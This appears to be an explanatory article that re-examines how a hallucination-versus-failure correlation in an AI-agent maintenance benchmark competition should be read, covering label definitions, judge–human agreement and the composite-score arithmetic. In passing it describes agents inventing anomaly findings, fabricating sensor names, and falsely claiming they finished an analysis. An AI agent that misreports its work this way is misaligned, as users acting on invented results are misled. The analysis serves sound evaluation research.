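# Hallucination rate as a predictor of failure in multi-step AI agent evaluations: how to read the correlation

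## The reported correlation and the terms needed to read it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, calling software tools and reading their results before it gives an answer. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring them. Benchmarks often report several scores, usually including the share of tasks the agent completed. Another may be its hallucination rate, the share of attempts in which the agent claimed or did something that the evidence available to it did not support. Agents with higher hallucination rates tend to complete fewer tasks.

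In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) reviewed a competition, run by researchers from IBM and elsewhere, for agents that answer questions about industrial maintenance. Across 22 tasks, they found a correlation of about −0.93 between hallucination rate and overall quality, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They concluded that hallucination is "a coupled rather than independent failure mode" and "a leading indicator of greater failure".

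"Coupled" means that two things move together, while "leading indicator" means that one moves before the other. A correlation is evidence that they move together, but it is not evidence of which moves first.

### One run, step by step

The tasks come from a benchmark called AssetOpsBench. Patel, Zhou and colleagues wrote its first 141 questions, or scenarios, over 18 months of work with reliability engineers (*AssetOpsBench*, 2025). By 2026 the benchmark had grown to 467 scenarios, according to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026). The questions concern equipment such as the chillers that cool data centres. The data behind them include 2.3 million sensor readings, about 4,200 maintenance work orders and 53 records of how machines fail. The main agent gets most of this data through four specialist agents: one fetches sensor data, one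 links failures to the sensors that can detect them, one runs forecasts and looks for anomalies, and one handles work orders.

In Scenario 507, the model must forecast how much energy Chiller 9 will use in the week of April 27, 2020. It first has to work out that "energy" means the chiller's power input sensor. It then requests that sensor's history from the sensor-data agent, which returns a short record with the number of readings found and the location of the file that holds them. The model reads the record and decides what to do next. It may pass the file to the forecasting agent and read that result too. This cycle of thinking, acting and observing repeats until the model decides it has finished or reaches the step limit. One full attempt is called a run, and the log of its steps is called a trajectory.

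In this scenario, the power reading was 0.0 from April 20 to April 25 because the chiller was not running, and the expected answer is that the data do not allow a forecast. An agent that produces a plausible number anyway has both hallucinated and failed the task. The results count this one mistake in two columns, which is enough to explain why those columns agree.

The competition used a different arrangement, plan-execute, in which the model writes the whole plan before any of it runs. Patel and colleagues give the example of asking which sensor on Chiller 6 best detects an overheating compressor. In the plan, the sensor-data agent first lists the sensors, and the failure-mode agent then receives that list. If the list came back empty and the model made up a sensor name, every later step would depend on the made-up name. In such a run, the hallucination really would come before the failure.

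### The competition and its six scores

The competition ran from September 21 to November 13, 2025, alongside CODS 2025, a data-science conference in India. ACM IKDD's *CODS 2025 Agentic AI Challenge* page listed a first prize of 50,000 rupees. The organisers counted 149 registered teams, whose members were most often undergraduates, and 300 submission attempts, 234 of which ran to completion. Only 11 teams received a ranking across both tracks.

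In the planning track, the code that carries out the plan stayed fixed, and teams could change only the prompt and code that produce the plan. In the execution track, the planning prompt stayed fixed, and teams changed whether some steps run in parallel, what context passes between them, and what happens when one fails. Every submission had to use the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B, so only the question and the code around the model vary. The data therefore can't show how a model that hallucinates often compares with one that hallucinates rarely.

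That model is old. Meta released Llama 3 on April 18, 2024, and even the 3.1 revision dates from that July, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Agents in *ShellBench* (2026), a November 2026 benchmark, run on models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. The model's age probably affects the hallucination rate a good deal. In the competition, 43.7% of development runs and 33.0% of hidden-phase runs contained a hallucination. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 12% for a newer model, Gemma-4-26B, on 40 scenarios from the same benchmark, or 5% with extended reasoning switched on. The set-up also affects the rate. Another team in the same collection of studies cut it from 93.5% to 35.6% by letting the agent skip a forecasting tool when it was already confident enough. The competition's rates therefore describe one generation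 of agents in one kind of set-up. Newer agents may hallucinate far less, and the link between hallucination and failure may or may not be the same for them.

The organisers scored submissions on 11 development scenarios while the competition was open, and then on 11 hidden ones. The published hidden questions again cover Chiller 6 and the same two pieces of equipment in the work-order questions, with Chiller 3 as the only new machine, although the organisers describe the hidden set as coming from "unseen asset classes". They matched each hidden scenario to a development scenario and measured how similar the wordings were, on a scale where 1 means the same. The average was 0.83. In the closest pair, at 0.984, the task is to summarise all events on a machine, for June 2020 in one question and for the first week of June in the other. Because the 22 scenarios are closer to 11 pairs than to 22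 unrelated tasks, a correlation across them rests on less independent evidence than 22 separate tasks would provide.

The 22 scenarios have 3,060 runs in total, with about 244 for each development scenario and 35 for each hidden one. Those counts are close to the 234 finished submissions and the 33 entries that the organisers took into the hidden phase, so a run is probably, in most cases, one submission's attempt at one question. The correlation is calculated from 22 pairs of averages, one pair per scenario, rather than from the individual runs.

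An LLM judge, a language model prompted to score another model's work, marked every run on six pass/fail sub-metrics. The right-hand column below shows the results for one submission that the organisers published as an illustration.

| Sub-metric | What the mark records | Runs marked, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | The agent did what the question asked, from start to finish | 8 |
| Data retrieval accuracy | It fetched the correct values from the data | 7 |
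| Generalized result verification | It checked its output against known constraints before returning it | 8 |
| Agent sequence correct | It called the tools in the right order | 9 |
| Clarity and justification | Its answer was coherent and gave reasons | 10 |
| Hallucinations | It made up content with no grounding in the data (here a mark is bad) | 2 |

On one question, this agent gave a well-written answer that was wrong throughout. It passed only the clarity check and was marked for hallucination. On another, it failed all five positive checks but was not marked for hallucination. *AssetOpsBench-Live* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a short paper on the competition platform, lists the subjectivity of the judge's scores as an unsolved problem and singles out hallucination.

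The organisers chose the six sub-metrics to cover "complementary and orthogonal" aspects of an agent's behaviour. Orthogonal is used loosely here to mean that each score can vary independently of the others. The stated purpose was to let a team distinguish an agent that completes tasks but hallucinates from one that sticks to the data but does things in the wrong order. A correlation of −0.93 is hard to reconcile with that design. If the hallucination score follows the others so closely, a team learns little from it that it could not learn from them. Either the aspects were not orthogonal in these agents, or something in the scoring made the scores correlate.

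### What Pearson's r measures

The reported figure is a Pearson correlation (r), which measures how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 (a perfect line sloping down) to +1 (a perfect line sloping up), with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship.

| Scenario | Hallucination rate (%) | Task completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80 |
| B | 20 | 90 |
| C | 30 | 60 |
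| D | 40 | 40 |
| E | 50 | 30 |

The averages are 30 and 60. For each scenario, take the distance of each number from its own average and multiply the two distances. Scenario A is 20 below average on hallucination and 20 above on completion, which gives −400. The five products add up to −1,500. The remaining step is to scale this total so that the units drop out. The squared distances add up to 1,000 for hallucination and 2,600 for completion, and the square root of 1,000 × 2,600 is about 1,612. Dividing −1,500 by 1,612 gives r = −0.93. In symbols:

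r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

An r of −0.93 still allows exceptions. For example, B hallucinates more than A but also completes more. Squaring r gives about 0.86, which means that a straight-line fit using one column accounts for about 86% of the variation in the other.

Swapping x and y leaves r unchanged, so r cannot show which one drives the other. The five invented rows are consistent with made-up sensor readings sending the agent off course. They are equally consistent with the agent failing to find the right records and then making something up to fill the gap. Or D and E may be harder questions with patchy data, and that difficulty may produce both the hallucinations and the failures. The rows also don't record the order of events, because each one averages the marks that the judge gave to completed runs.

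r also depends on how widely the numbers spread. If a newer agent hallucinated in between 3% and 7% of runs on every scenario, small accidents in the data could swamp the pattern and pull r towards zero, even if each single hallucination did as much damage as before.

The competition's "overall quality" is a composite score, the average of the five positive sub-metrics minus the hallucination rate, so the hallucination rate is part of both quantities that the organisers correlated.

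### Three readings of the same number

A leading indicator changes before the outcome does and so helps to predict it. If hallucination is one, a developer would watch for it while the agent is working, and would stop the run or call in a person at the first unsupported claim. A rise in the rate from one version of the agent to the next would be a warning even if task completion had not yet dropped. This is useful only if the hallucination appears early enough to act on and improves on a prediction made from the question's difficulty alone.

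A coupled symptom moves with failure because both have the same cause or because the same definition feeds both. The work-order questions are the obvious candidate here. They make up the three hardest scenarios in each phase, which Patel and colleagues attribute to weak reasoning over long maintenance histories. If that weakness causes both the failures and the invented answers, it is what needs fixing. Telling the agent never to make anything up might turn a false answer into an admission that it could not find the records. That would be an improvement, because a technician who acts on an invented work order is worse off than one who gets no answer, but the agent would still fail the task.

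An independent failure mode can appear or disappear without changing the rest of an agent's performance. After the competition, the organisers rejected this reading of hallucination, though they had assumed something close to it when they picked orthogonal sub-metrics. A developer who accepted it would treat hallucination as a separate problem, for instance by adding a step that checks every figure in the answer against what the tools returned. The developer would also report the hallucination rate separately and set an acceptable limit for it, since an agent could complete most of its tasks and still include invented details in its reports.

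The readings overlap when a symptom appears early, because monitoring for it can then help predict failure even though suppressing it would not prevent failure. The organisers' conclusion combines coupling and leading in this way, but each claim needs its own evidence. Evidence of coupling would be scores that move together even when neither is part of the other's formula. To show that hallucination leads failure, someone has to mark where in each trajectory the first unsupported claim appears and where the task goes wrong.

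## Checking what the hallucination label counts

Agent studies use the word "hallucination" for different things. In some, skipping a step or giving up early counts as hallucination, even if the agent made nothing up. A hallucination rate that includes these behaviours will rise and fall with the failure rate because it partly counts failures. The correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing exactly which behaviours a study labels as hallucination.

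### An empty result and an invented anomaly

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on a question from AssetOpsBench, the benchmark that supplied the competition's tasks. The agent has to say whether the condenser water flow in Chiller 6 showed any anomalies in the week of April 27, 2020. It downloads the sensor history and checks that the file contains the right sensor. It then calls the anomaly-detection tool, which returns neither a result nor an error message. The component that writes the final answer reports that anomalies were detected.

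Almost anyone would call this a hallucination. Badave and colleagues give it two labels, one for inventing the finding and one for claiming to have finished an analysis that produced no result.

Small changes to the story make it harder to classify. If the agent had stopped after the empty result and told the user that it could not answer, it would have failed the task without making anything up. If the week really had contained anomalies, the agent would have invented its finding and still given the right answer. If the label is wrong in cases like these, hallucination and failure will look more closely linked than they are.

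### Four definitions

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run, or what the agent can currently observe. The invented anomaly conflicts with an observation. They treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions, so an agent that opens the wrong page because it doesn't know the software has made a mistake but has not hallucinated. They excluded runs that failed for reasons like this from the benchmark.

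Zhang and colleagues classify actual behaviour more loosely than this definition. In one of their examples, an agent can't get a chat program to send a file. The agent tells the user so, asks them to send the file by hand, and marks the task as not completed. They list this under hallucinated behaviour, though they concede that such agents do not imagine a success.

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels a run as hallucinated whenever its final answer differs from the correct one. It excludes runs that end without an answer, so the label covers wrong answers that look complete. Annotators then sort the causes into 5 categories (planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use) with 14 subcategories. They attribute 45 of the 443 hallucinated runs to a mathematical error and 73 to incorrect messages from the user, though believing a mistaken user is hardly making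 something up. A lucky guess, like the one about Chiller 6, would count as free of hallucination because the answer is correct. In this dataset, the correlation between hallucination and a correct answer is therefore −1 by definition.

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, study agents that operate apps by looking at the screen. Their definition uses a quantity Q(s, a), which is the reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as it can, given only what it can see. If a* is the best available action, the agent hallucinates when it prefers some other action a to a* and

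Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) > δ

where δ is a tolerance for small mistakes. This avoids blaming an agent for information that was never on the screen. But it also makes a hallucination, more or less, any confident choice that clearly hurts the agent's chances. Four of their eight subtypes are errors of perception, such as seeing a button that isn't there, and four are errors of reasoning, such as ignoring the instruction for the current step. If the agent departs from the reference action but reaches a valid outcome anyway, Jin and colleagues count no fatal hallucination.

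Badave and colleagues count a thought or action as a hallucination if it conflicts with earlier tool results, the task specification, or the role of the agent that produced it. The specification includes the task's goals, so on a strict reading, an agent that does something other than what the task asked has hallucinated.

| Source | What triggers the label | Does a skipped step count? | Does a false claim of completion count? |
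|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Action unfaithful to instructions, history or observations | Yes, for example when the agent silently drops an impossible step | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Wrong final answer | Yes, as a missing tool call, if the answer is wrong | If the answer is wrong, though it has no category of its own |
| Jin and colleagues | Preferring a clearly worse action | Yes, as an ignored instruction | Under the general definition, though it has no subtype of its own |
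| Badave and colleagues | Conflict with evidence, task or role | Yes | Yes |

All four therefore count at least some skipped steps as hallucinations, and skipping a step is often just how a task fails. Some researchers make little distinction between hallucination and failure. For example, *Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) lists categories that closely follow those in *AgentHallu* and calls them both failures and hallucinations.

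Overlap can also come from the scoring. The judge in *MIRAGE-Bench* gives each action a single grade: 0 for hallucinated, 1 for incomplete, or 2 for faithful. The hallucination rate is the share of zeros, and the "utility score" is the average grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Across the 13 models in the results, the two correlate at about −0.98, stronger than the competition's −0.93. This correlation comes almost entirely from the grading scheme, because a model with fewer zeros will nearly always have a higher average.

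Researchers can define the label without reference to success. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes real agent runs and edits a hallucination into them, such as an unsupported premise in the plan, an invented tool parameter or a distorted reading of a tool's result. The label then depends only on the edit, but the data contain no natural hallucination rate, because the researchers decide how many hallucinations to insert. Labelling is also hard. The best of 14 models scored 72% at telling edited runs from originals in English and 65% in Chinese, compared with 50% for guessing.

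### Trajel: 225 runs with human labels

The run about Chiller 6 comes from Trajel, Badave and colleagues' dataset. Trajel is especially useful here because it uses the competition's benchmark and adds human labels. It contains 225 runs by six model configurations on 42 questions. The models are identified only by number, so it is hard to say how well the results apply to current agents. An LLM judge and a human reviewer both labelled every run, with the human spending about 8 to 12 minutes on each.

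The reviewers found a hallucination in 153 of the 224 runs with a complete label, or 68.3%. The rate ranged from 52.4% to 81.0% by model. Even the lowest is above the competition's rates. Trajel's broader definition may explain part of the difference, but the models and questions differ too.

Each hallucination has one or more of five types:

| Type | What it covers | Human labels | Share of labels | Kappa, judge against human |
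|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Skipping, reordering or inventing a required step, or claiming to have done it | 95 | 38.5% | 0.613 |
| Factual | A claim that the data contradict | 65 | 26.3% | 0.595 |
| Scope | An agent acting or making claims outside its role | 49 | 19.8% | 0.656 |
| Logical | A conclusion that does not follow from its premises | 21 | 8.5% | 0.211 |
| Referential | A mention of something that never appeared earlier in the run | 17 | 6.9% | 0.176 |

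The shares are percentages of 247 type labels, and nearly half of the hallucinated runs have more than one. The procedural type accounts for 38.5% of the labels but appears in 62% of the runs to which reviewers gave at least one type (95 of 154). (The count is 154 rather than 153 because one run has types but no complete yes/no label.) The procedural type also overlaps most obviously with failure, since an agent that skips a required step will often fail for that reason.

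The judge and the reviewers worked from different rules. The judge's prompt describes a procedural hallucination as skipping necessary steps, stopping early, or claiming success without finishing the required reasoning. It describes a scope hallucination as answering a different question or changing the target of the task, which differs from the paper's own definition of scope. The prompt also includes the expected answer. Under the reviewers' rules, a failure counts as a hallucination only if there is clear evidence that the agent fabricated information.

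In one version of the Chiller 6 run, the agent gives up after the empty result and says so. Under the reviewers' rules, this is an ordinary failure. A judge following its prompt faithfully could mark the run as a hallucination or not, because the prompt counts stopping early as a hallucination but exempts an agent that correctly reports a limitation.

The reviewers probably did not apply their stricter rule consistently either, since the type they used most includes skipped steps, which are not in themselves fabrications.

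### How well the judge and the reviewers agreed

The judge and the reviewers gave the same yes/no verdict on 176 of 224 runs, or 78.6%. That sounds better than it is, because both of them said "hallucinated" most of the time. If each had handed out labels at random, but at the same rates as before, they would still have agreed on 60.6% of runs. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by measuring how much of the remaining distance they covered:

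κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.7857 − 0.6062) / (1 − 0.6062) ≈ 0.456

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. People usually call 0.456 moderate.

Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference for rare labels. The judge and the reviewers agreed on the referential type in 204 of 225 runs, or 91%, but in 201 of those neither had used the label. At least one of them used it in 24 runs, and both did in only 3, so kappa is 0.176. Kappa for the logical type is only slightly higher, at 0.211. An LLM judge's labels for these two types would therefore be mostly noise.

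Badave and colleagues describe the overall kappa as agreement between annotators, but it measures agreement between the model judge and a human reviewer. Only one person reviewed each run, so the data can't be used to estimate how often two people would agree. Badave and colleagues also call the review blind, although each reviewer's file contained the judge's verdict, with an instruction to ignore it at first. If some reviewers looked at the verdict too early, the real agreement is lower.

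High agreement between annotators doesn't prove that a label is well defined. In *AgentHallu*, annotators initially agreed on 98.9% of yes/no labels because they only had to compare the final answer with the correct one. When they had to name the category of hallucination, agreement dropped to 81.9%.

In Trajel, the judge flagged 36 runs that the reviewers considered clean and missed 12 that they flagged. It sometimes labeled a tool failure as a factual hallucination when the agent had merely reported the error, and it often labeled repetition as hallucination. These mistakes probably strengthen the correlation with failure, because they put extra labels on runs that were already going wrong. Random mistakes would weaken it. The competition's labels could have the same bias.

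### Hallucination and the other five scores

The AssetOpsBench framework also marks each run on the five positive sub-metrics that the competition used. For the 213 runs with a full set of marks, Badave and colleagues compared each one with hallucination:

| Sub-metric | Hallucination rate if passed | Hallucination rate if failed | r | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and justification | 9.1% | 94.3% | −0.833 | 0.908 |
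| Task completion | 2.3% | 90.0% | −0.786 | 0.853 |
| Result verification | 6.4% | 91.0% | −0.784 | 0.863 |
| Data retrieval accuracy | 43.0% | 89.6% | −0.502 | 0.771 |
| Agent sequence correct | 43.7% | 86.6% | −0.453 | 0.738 |

These correlations are across individual runs rather than scenario averages, so their sizes aren't directly comparable with the competition's −0.93. They also involve no composite score, so the competition's formula can't have produced them.

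The percentages are precise enough to recover the counts behind them. For task completion:

| | Hallucination | No hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 1 | 42 |
| Not completed | 153 | 17 |

With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the usual formula gives r = −0.786. The correlation can't reach −1 because the numbers of completed runs (43) and clean runs (59) differ. The strongest value these totals allow is about −0.81, so the observed correlation is nearly as strong as it could be.

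AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen clean run, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The score in this case is whether the run failed a sub-metric. Of the 154 hallucinated runs, 149 failed on clarity, as did 9 of the 59 clean ones. The chance that the hallucinated run failed and the clean run passed is 149/154 × 50/59, or about 0.82. Ties occur in about 17.5% of pairs and add half of that, which brings the AUC to about 0.908.

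The best detector that Badave and colleagues trained to read the runs scored only 0.689. They conclude that simple marks such as clarity could serve as real-time warnings. However, the framework produces those marks only after the run has ended, when the grader can see the outcome, and the trained detector had no such judgments to rely on.

The table's hallucinated runs total 154, the same number that reviewers labeled with at least one hallucination type, so the table probably uses human labels. It can't use the Trajel judge's labels, because that judge flagged 178 runs, and at least 166 would remain after removing the 12 runs with missing marks.

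### How much of this follows from the definitions

Only one of the 154 runs labeled as hallucinated completed its task, which is suspiciously few. By the paper's definition, a scope hallucination can be correct content that came from the wrong agent, and an agent could easily produce that and still finish the task. Yet if the table uses the reviewers' labels, at least 48 of their 49 scope labels are on runs that failed. Perhaps agents that stray outside their roles are usually failing already. It seems at least as likely that reviewers looked less hard for hallucinations when the outcome was good, or that they used "scope" in the judge's sense of answering the wrong question.

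The high figure for clarity also seems to be partly due to wording. Badave and colleagues describe runs that fail the clarity check as lacking clear, grounded reasoning. "Ungrounded" is close to a definition of hallucination, so a failed clarity check and a hallucination label may often record the same observation.

The sequence score has the weakest correlation with hallucination of the five scores, even though the procedural type explicitly includes calling the tools in the wrong order. If the definitions alone explained the correlations, this one should be among the strongest. Agents got the order wrong in 19 runs that have no hallucination label, and got it right in 31 runs that do. The reviewers also left 17 failed runs unlabelled, so they did not simply copy failure into the hallucination column.

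I.e. the definitions probably explain a good part of the correlation between hallucination and failure, but not all of it.

### Striking the conditions that restate failure

To check a benchmark of this kind, start by collecting everything that told the labellers what to mark: the definition, the judge's prompt with its examples, and the instructions to human reviewers. These can disagree, as they do in Trajel, and what counts is the version behind the published numbers. Write out each condition separately, and ask whether an agent could meet it and still complete the task. If it couldn't, the condition restates failure. For Trajel's judge prompt, the list might look like this:

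| Condition | Could the agent still complete the task? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stops early | No | Strike |
| Answers a different question | No | Strike |
| Skips a necessary step | Hardly ever, if the step really is necessary | Strike |
| Claims success without finishing | No, but the claim is also false | Count separately |
| Gives incorrect information | Sometimes, if the error is not in the final answer | Keep only if it conflicts with what the tools returned |
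| Refers to a tool or sensor that does not exist | Yes, if it recovers | Keep |
| Contradicts its own earlier reasoning | Yes | Keep |

False claims of success are real and harmful hallucinations, but they need to be analyzed separately because an agent can make one only when it hasn't finished the task. Their correlation with failure therefore follows from the definition and isn't evidence about the agent. The share of failed runs in which the agent claimed success is more useful, since it measures how often a user would be misled when a run fails.

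The last step is to remove the struck conditions and recalculate the correlation. Badave and colleagues don't publish the types for each run, but their totals allow a rough version. If the procedural type no longer counted, runs with only that label would no longer count as hallucinated. Of the 95 runs with the procedural label, at least 20 have only that label, because only 75 runs have more than one type. At most 68 do, because the other 27 also have a factual label. That would leave between 86 and 134 hallucinated runs, and the correlation with task completion would weaken from −0.79 to somewhere between −0.66 and −0.39.

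Removing all the procedural labels is a harsh test, because they also cover invented steps, which should still count as hallucinations. Removing only the labels for skipped steps would weaken the correlation less, while also removing the scope labels that mean "answered the wrong question" would weaken it further. Either way, a substantial correlation would probably remain, but hallucination and failure would look much less like two names for the same thing.

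The competition's label is harder to test this way because it is a single yes/no mark without types. Its description, made-up content with no grounding in the data, does not restate failure. The judge also left at least one thoroughly failed run unmarked. The overlap is therefore probably smaller than in Trajel. Someone could check by rereading a sample of the marked runs, without seeing the other scores, and noting what each agent made up.

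## Recomputing the correlation from the published table

For each of the 22 scenarios, Patel and colleagues published the share of runs that earned each of the six marks. This is enough to take the composite score apart and see where the −0.93 comes from. If H is the hallucination rate and M is the mean of the other five sub-metrics, the composite C is:

M = (completion + retrieval + verification + sequence + clarity) / 5

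C = M − H

In scenario Q400, for example, a request for one machine's work orders from 2017, the five positive rates are 0.008, 0.008, 0.025, 0.605 and 0.584. Their mean is 0.246. Subtracting the hallucination rate of 0.753 gives −0.507, the value in the paper.

Each positive sub-metric counts for a fifth of M, so the hallucination rate has five times as much weight in C as any other sub-metric. An agent gets 0 for a run if it passes all five checks but makes something up, or if it fails all five without making anything up. The competition ranked teams by a different formula, but "overall quality" in the claim about hallucination means C.

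The table lists the scenarios from the lowest hallucination rate to the highest. Scenarios with the same pair number are the development and hidden versions of a similar question.

| Scenario | Phase | Subject | Pair | H | Task completion | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q201 | Hidden | Forecasting tools | 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Q7 | Hidden | Sensor data | 1 | 0.086 | 0.857 | 0.897 |
| Q11 | Hidden | Sensor data | 2 | 0.114 | 0.743 | 0.777 |
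| Q204 | Development | Forecasting tools | 6 | 0.131 | 0.807 | 0.828 |
| Q203 | Development | Forecasting tools | 5 | 0.139 | 0.791 | 0.820 |
| Q5 | Development | Sensor data | 1 | 0.143 | 0.811 | 0.828 |
| Q108 | Hidden | Failure modes | 4 | 0.143 | 0.771 | 0.789 |
| Q605 | Hidden | End-to-end | 10 | 0.171 | 0.657 | 0.714 |
| Q606 | Hidden | End-to-end | 11 | 0.171 | 0.743 | 0.823 |
| Q205 | Hidden | Forecasting tools | 6 | 0.200 | 0.743 | 0.771 |
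| Q106 | Development | Failure modes | 4 | 0.266 | 0.713 | 0.748 |
| Q107 | Hidden | Failure modes | 3 | 0.286 | 0.657 | 0.691 |
| Q604 | Development | End-to-end | 10 | 0.331 | 0.550 | 0.625 |
| Q114 | Development | Failure modes | 3 | 0.439 | 0.447 | 0.552 |
| Q607 | Development | End-to-end | 11 | 0.459 | 0.397 | 0.508 |
| Q8 | Development | Sensor data | 2 | 0.520 | 0.225 | 0.349 |
| Q405 | Development | Work orders | 8 | 0.731 | 0.000 | 0.105 |
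| Q400 | Development | Work orders | 7 | 0.753 | 0.008 | 0.246 |
| Q403 | Hidden | Work orders | 7 | 0.800 | 0.000 | 0.212 |
| Q410 | Hidden | Work orders | 8 | 0.800 | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Q411 | Hidden | Work orders | 9 | 0.857 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| Q424 | Development | Work orders | 9 | 0.901 | 0.000 | 0.136 |

Apart from the first row, M falls fairly steadily as H rises. The correlation between H and C is −0.93, so the published figure was calculated correctly. Patel and colleagues don't report the correlation between H and M, which is −0.75. That coefficient and the others below are calculated from their numbers.

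### How much of the −0.93 comes from the formula

Suppose agents did equally well on the other five sub-metrics in every scenario, with M always at 0.6. C would then be 0.6 − H, and its correlation with H would be exactly −1, even though the hallucination rate would carry no information about the rest of the agents' work.

M does vary in the real data, so the effect is weaker, but it doesn't go away. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together before any scaling, and the covariance of H with C splits into two parts:

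cov(H, M − H) = cov(H, M) − var(H)

The first part is the relationship that the claim is about. The second is the variance of H, which appears because H is being compared partly with itself. It pulls the result downwards whatever the agents did. To turn the covariance into a correlation, divide it by the standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) of H and C:

r(H, C) = (r · s_M − s_H) / √(s_M² + s_H² − 2 · r · s_M · s_H)

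Here r is the correlation between H and M, and s_H and s_M are their standard deviations. Across the 22 scenarios, s_H is 0.294, s_M is 0.302 and r is −0.750. The numerator is then −0.521 and the denominator is 0.558, which gives −0.934.

If H and M were unrelated, r would be 0 and the formula would give −0.294 / 0.422, or about −0.70. The organisers could therefore have found a correlation of −0.70 even if hallucination had no relation to the other five scores. If agents did better on the other sub-metrics where they hallucinated more, with an r of +0.5, the composite would still correlate with hallucination at −0.48. That correlation would reach zero only if r were about +0.97.

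The heavy weight on H causes most of this. If C had instead averaged all six sub-metrics equally, with the absence of hallucination as the sixth, unrelated scores would have given a correlation of only −0.19, and the real data would have given −0.82.

Karl Pearson described a version of this problem in 1897. If three measurements x, y and z are unrelated but equally variable, the ratios x/z and y/z still correlate at about 0.5, because both contain z. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* quotes his advice that "a statement of the amount of spurious correlation ought always to be made". For the competition, the spurious correlation to state would be −0.70.

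Stroke research offers a closer parallel. Researchers often compare a patient's first score, X, with the improvement since then, Y − X. The improvement contains X with a minus sign, just as C contains H. *Recovery after stroke* uses the formula above to show how the spreads of X and Y alone can produce a strong correlation. When the two scores are unrelated and equally spread, the correlation is about −0.71, a standard example that *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* also discusses. The competition's figure is so close to this because H and M happen to have nearly equal spreads.

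Researchers in that field disagree about whether such correlations are worthless. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* argues that there is a real pattern in how patients recover, but agrees that the right benchmark for unrelated scores is −0.71 rather than 0. It recommends using the correlation between the two original scores, which here means correlating H with M.

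Because the composite quality score includes hallucination, the statement that hallucination goes with low quality is partly true by definition. Including it is reasonable, since hallucination does make an agent's work worse, and a company choosing between agents might well want such a score. But Patel and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a sign of "broader task failure", and to support that they need a measure of failure that leaves hallucination out.

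The same problem affects a second piece of evidence in the paper, that every scenario with a composite below zero has a hallucination rate of at least 0.5 and every scenario with a composite above 0.5 has a rate of 0.20 or less. A composite below zero means that H is larger than M. Since M can't be more than 1, a composite above 0.5 requires H to be below 0.5. The formula therefore guarantees a good part of the pattern, although the data are more clearly separated than it requires.

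Marking errors also affect the two correlations differently. If a judge wrongly marks a few runs in one scenario as hallucinated, H goes up and C goes down by the same amount, so random errors in H tend to make the correlation between H and C more negative. In a correlation between H and M, such errors would normally hide part of the relationship.

### The correlations without the shared term

The remedy is to compare H with the other sub-metrics, either one at a time or through M. With only 22 scenarios, each coefficient also needs a range of uncertainty, which the statistician Ronald Fisher's method provides. It first converts r to a scale on which the sampling error has roughly the same size everywhere:

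z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For H with M, z is −0.973. The standard error is 1 / √(22 − 3), or 0.229, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from −1.423 to −0.524. Converted back to r, these limits are −0.89 and −0.48.

| Hallucination rate compared with | r, all 22 scenarios | 95% interval | r without Q201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite C | −0.93 | −0.97 to −0.84 | −1.00 |
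| Task completion | −0.82 | −0.92 to −0.61 | −0.99 |
| Data retrieval accuracy | −0.81 | −0.92 to −0.60 | −0.99 |
| Result verification | −0.81 | −0.92 to −0.59 | −0.98 |
| Clarity and justification | −0.61 | −0.82 to −0.25 | −0.96 |
| Agent sequence correct | −0.45 | −0.73 to −0.04 | −0.78 |
| M, the mean of these five | −0.75 | −0.89 to −0.48 | −0.98 |

Hallucination still correlates with failure when it is removed from the score. Even the weak end of the interval for M is well away from zero. For C, the baseline is −0.70, and the whole interval is more negative than that, which again suggests a real relationship beyond what the arithmetic alone produces.

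Completion, retrieval and verification correlate closely with the hallucination rate, but the order of the tool calls correlates with it much less. In Q403, agents called the tools in the right order in 63% of runs but never completed the task, and they hallucinated in 80% of runs. So an agent can follow a sensible sequence of steps and still return invented records.

Clarity's correlation is also much weaker here than in Trajel, where it was the strongest of the five, though Trajel's figures are for individual runs.

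### Q201, where every mark is zero

The last column of the table differs from the others because of one scenario, Q201 ("What types of time series analysis are supported?"). All 35 of its runs scored zero on all six sub-metrics, so it has both the lowest hallucination rate and the lowest M of the 22 scenarios. A straight line through the other 21 scenarios would put M at about 0.95 for a scenario with no hallucinations.

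Removing Q201 changes the correlation between H and M from −0.75 to −0.98. Removing any other single scenario leaves it between −0.72 and −0.75. Pernet, Wilcox and Rousselet (2013), in *Robust Correlation Analyses*, warn that a single outlier can make Pearson's r a highly inaccurate summary of the data, and Q201 is a very clear example.

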